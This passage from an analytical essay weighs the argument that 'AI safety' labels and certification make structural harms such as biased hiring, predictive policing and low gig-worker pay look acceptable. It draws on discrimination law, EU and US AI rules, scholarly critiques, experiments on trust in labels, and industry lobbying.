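The fourth step, that structurally harmful AI can count as safe, follows if "safe" means that a company has complied with a law like SB 53. A developer could fully comply with that law while a bank used its model to discriminate. But this conclusion is limited. A carmaker whose cars pass every crash test can still owe its workers wages, and the test results would not be a defence if the workers sued.

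A bank using AI would still have to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids American lenders to discriminate by sex and requires them to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Congress passed it in 1974, so the right to reasons that Deepak P finds missing from the safety debate has existed in American lending for half a century. Employers are still bound by the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even though the guidance on how it applies to hiring software is gone.

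The fourth step is even weaker in Europe, because one law covers both safety and discrimination. The Commission intended the AI Act to supplement existing non-discrimination law with "specific requirements that aim to minimise the risk of algorithmic discrimination". Once the high-risk rules apply, hiring software trained on badly biased data could violate the Act itself.

These other laws do not fully resolve Deepak P's concern, because a person who suspects discrimination still needs evidence. The EU's 2026 amendments may help a little. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation about an AI system through the national regulator, which must request it from the company if necessary. They could then look for patterns that no single applicant can see, but developers of high-risk systems do not have to produce most of the relevant documents until December 2027.

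Ravi has less legal protection. If the law treats him as self-employed, a minimum wage may not apply to him, and no discrimination law limits the commission an app can charge. An app could therefore underpay him and still be both safe and legal, and preventing that would require a change in labour law.

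## Whether a safety label makes harm acceptable

Deepak P's argument ends with a prediction that once a product has passed tests for visible harm and been called "safe", buyers and officials will stop asking who else it hurts.

Predictive policing, one of his examples, shows how a safety label might make harm acceptable. Suppose a police force buys software that predicts where crimes will happen. The software learns from arrest records, so it sends officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrol most, where they make more arrests. The vendor has a certificate showing that the software doesn't crash and that hackers can't tamper with it. When the city council asks about racial bias, the police chief produces the certificate. The council may be satisfied even though nobody has tested for bias.

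Deepak P does not show that a safety label has made harm acceptable. He names no certification scheme and writes only that harmful AI "could be fomented" under a safety label. The press reports he cites on predictive policing and gig workers' pay date from July 2020 and May 2023, before the Bletchley summit. They are some evidence that the harms are real, but also that police forces and platforms did not need a safety label to use such systems. For his prediction to come true, a label would have to make these systems more common or harder to challenge.

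### How other critics think it happens

Other scholars have criticised AI safety on similar grounds, but most of their arguments do not depend on anyone misreading a label.

Some months before the summit, Lazar and Nelson observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They called the technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical one, which would study the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises their case as a call for companies to be accountable and for a wider range of people to have a say in which values count. They are concerned with who defines safety, and they want to improve the field rather than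 discredit it. Lazar later helped organise a workshop on this approach, where he recommended combining deep technical work with an understanding of incentives and power, according to the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society.

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, fears that campaigners against surveillance and the decline of workers' power will end up checking audits and risk reports. His example comes from *The First Civil Right*, a book on American prisons by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and it spoke of a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this helped to legitimise lawful violence. The government set about modernising the police, and many reformers could only ask whether officials followed proper procedure when they arrested or executed someone.

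This could happen even if everyone understood exactly what a certificate covered. It would also matter more to Ravi, the driver in the Policy Circle essay, than to the rejected job applicant. An honest audit might find a pattern of discrimination in the employer's results, but no audit will lower Ravi's commission. Still, Chen's evidence is a single historical parallel, and the Biden executive order that prompted his article did not last long enough to test it.

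In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology accused the summit of safety-washing, which means using the language of safety to improve the image of a product or company without reducing the harm at issue. He argued that world leaders had lent legitimacy to methods that have little to do with safety engineering. Companies train a model to give more acceptable answers, but Dobbe argued that the harm comes from how the model interacts with people and other systems, so such training offers only a "safety veneer". Deepak P used nearly the same phrase a few months later.

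Dobbe expected certification to make things worse by helping companies keep their models secret, and he compared it with a food scandal. The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanuts with salmonella despite a certification system, and nine people died. When tests came back positive, its chief executive ordered staff to repeat them until one was negative.

The comparison does not quite fit Deepak P's argument, because the peanut company's test results were misleading, while his imagined certificate is accurate: the hiring software really would pass its security tests. A more honest inspector would have caught the salmonella, but would not catch the discrimination unless the standard covered it. Dobbe also makes a stronger claim about the technology than Deepak P does. He calls a safe frontier model an "oxymoron" because nobody fully understands what such complex software should and should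 not do, and he reached the same conclusion about general-purpose AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). If he is right, a safety label on such a model would be wrong even about visible harm.

Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, suggest that some safety work may add to the harm. They discuss chatbots with humanlike personalities, to which users can become attached. They argue that people who think in terms of safety treat the resulting harm as a malfunction or a user's mistake, and respond with a disclosure or a better-behaved personality. But users may become attached more easily to a better-behaved chatbot, and companies profit from the attachment. Maeda and Buening would rather treat the harm as structural and have outside regulators limit those profits. Their argument resembles Deepak P's second step, since the product does harm by working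 as intended, but it depends on whether users do become more attached to well-behaved chatbots.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

People who work on AI safety have mostly replied to a different accusation, that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention or money away from present harms (crowding out). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) names the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell among those who make it. It also names Nick Clegg, who was a senior executive at Meta, so at least one large company has found the accusation useful too.

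The mathematician Olle Häggström, who says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, thinks the accusation is premature. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he argues that whether attention to safety crowds out attention to ethics is an empirical question. It would if people had a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society. But news about extinction risk might also make people take AI's effects more seriously in general, and some of that interest could extend to work on bias.

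Häggström cites two preliminary studies. In the first, Erich Grunewald looked at the period after spring 2023, when two open letters about advanced AI received wide press coverage. Web searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose, the researchers gained social media followers faster, and foundations continued to fund their organisations. Grunewald also estimated that when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Häggström concedes that these trends don't establish cause and effect, because too many other things could explain them.

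The second study was an experiment that Daniel Friedrich ran for a four-week course project and described in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*. He surveyed students about both kinds of risk and varied which they considered first. In a summary, *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, he reports that among the 82 respondents, those who worried more about one kind tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28. Those who considered AI safety first were more supportive of policies against AI bias. These results are suggestive at best because the sample was so small.

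*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 10,800 people in three preregistered experiments. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of present harms. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi reported no such result.

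| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 (3,000 people) | Experiment 2 (3,000) | Experiment 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The −0.42 narrowly missed significance. It is the only result that fits crowding out, because people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. It did not recur in the third experiment, where people also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

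This is fairly good evidence against crowding out among the public, at least in the minutes after reading the news. It is weaker evidence about ministers and funders, who have to divide limited budgets. The UK government dropped bias from its institute's focus in 2025 despite public concern about it.

Neither Häggström nor Hoes and Gilardi mention Deepak P, and their replies answer the wider group of critiques better than they answer him, because a safety label can make a product look respectable without diverting anyone's attention or money. A safety certificate gives assurance about a particular product, which a headline about extinction does not. The city council might care about racial bias just as much as before and still approve the policing software, because the certificate makes its members think somebody has checked.

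Häggström's other reply is that the case for dismissing AI safety depends on whether extreme risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, has called it a "ghost story". If she is right, he says, there is a strong case for spending AI safety money on something else. But he thinks machines far better than people at the skills needed to take power are possible, may arrive soon, and could have goals that conflict with ours. This is a good reply to anyone who wants less safety research, but Deepak P does not ask for less. A city could need protection from an AI catastrophe and still be misled by a safety certificate on its policing software.

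### What labels do to trust

Experiments on certification labels come closer to testing his prediction. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, a sample that matched the Swiss census. The survey described AI with and without a label in three low-stakes situations, such as recommending music, and three high-stakes ones (medical diagnosis, loans and hiring). People trusted AI more and were more willing to use it when it had a label, and the label made a bigger difference when the stakes were high. Hiring and credit are among the uses that concern Deepak P most.

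In three further experiments, reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) found that even a simple label raised trust and people's intention to use the AI. A label that also listed principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect. The result for the simple label better supports Deepak P's argument, because people who trust a system more without learning what the inspectors checked could easily assume that the inspectors checked everything.

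Seeing a labelled system also lowered people's trust in unlabelled ones. This supports the prediction in Policy Circle that "Safe AI" labels would give large companies a competitive advantage if smaller firms could not afford them.

Other researchers found that quality marks had little effect. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, report that seals generally made no difference, although people trusted the AI more if they trusted the institution behind the seal. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Some had a software adviser with no quality mark, some had one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, and some had one with a mathematical proof that it considered their preferences. A control group had a certified human adviser. The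 certificate and the proof had almost no effect on trust, but trust changed substantially when people learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed.

Tausch and colleagues suggest that the results may be mixed because labels help only a system that people do not already trust. But their finding about success and failure may matter more for structural harm. An investor eventually sees a loss and can stop trusting the adviser, but the rejected applicant never finds out whether the software was wrong about her, and the employer sees only the people it hired. If experience usually corrects misplaced trust in a label, it will do so least often in cases like hers.

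These researchers studied ordinary people who might use AI or be affected by it, but employers, insurers and police forces choose most of the systems that Deepak P describes. A procurement officer may read a certificate more carefully than a member of the public would, or may just want a document to file. Trusting an unfamiliar system is also different from accepting one known to be unfair. A label might make people more willing to use a hiring program but have no effect once a newspaper reported that the program discriminated.

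### What a certificate would cover

The label in the Swiss survey is the Digital Trust Label, a real label developed by a foundation called the Swiss Digital Initiative. Companies volunteer for it. As Scharowski and colleagues explain, outside auditors check a product against 35 criteria, and a committee of auditing experts reviews their report. Twelve of the criteria concern security, eight data protection, nine reliability and six the fair treatment of users. Most of the criteria therefore deal with the kinds of harm that Deepak P associates with safety. But the company must also treat all users equally and not use their data to discriminate in price or service. An insurer that charges discriminatory premiums should therefore fail the audit, although Deepak P expects such insurers to benefit from a safety label.

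The label would help Ravi less because its fairness criteria protect users, and a ride-hailing company could argue that its users are the passengers. Fairness is also hard to certify. Interviewees wanted independent audits but pointed out that "fairness" can mean different things.

Governments have so far been cautious about declaring AI safe, and the British institute said from the start that it would not do so. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under what the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first such state law. The law resembles California's SB 53, so the auditors will probably concentrate on catastrophic risk. A developer could advertise a good audit, but it would be weak evidence that the developer's AI does no harm when used in hiring or policing.

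Europe will have something closer to an official label. When the EU's rules for high-risk AI apply in December 2027, developers will have to put the CE mark, familiar from toys and electrical goods, on hiring software and some software that allocates work. Most will be able to assess their own compliance. The fictional Suber app would probably need the mark because it gives drivers work based on their ratings. The company would have to manage risks to the drivers' fundamental rights, but it could then display the mark and still take the same share of Ravi's fares.

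This is almost exactly the situation Deepak P predicts, except that someone would still have to take the mark as approval of the commission. That seems unlikely, since few parents take the CE mark on a toy as a sign that the factory pays its workers well. Such confusion is more plausible with discrimination, because people may reasonably expect an inspector of hiring software to have checked for it. In Europe, the inspector will at least have to apply rules about biased data.

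### Do large companies want safety rules?

Deepak P cites large companies' enthusiasm for AI safety as evidence that they would gain from it. If their heads welcome AI safety, he reasons, it probably does not threaten their dominance and may help them carry on as before. But an executive might support safety rules because they cost little, because they cost rivals more, or because the executive fears the technology.

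Some of the enthusiasm may also have been insincere. In 2023, Dobbe accused OpenAI of asking politicians for regulation while quietly lobbying against it. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. The governor vetoed it. The industry has since divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder bill, shortly before it became law in September 2025. But the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend opposing strict AI regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

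Companies would have had little reason to fight these laws if the laws mainly gave them a veneer of safety. Their opposition weakens Deepak P's inference from their enthusiasm for AI safety but does not refute it, because a company can advertise a voluntary certificate and still oppose a law with fines. The laws are harder to reconcile with his prediction about small firms, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on large developers. Most of the compliance costs therefore fall on the companies he expected to benefit.
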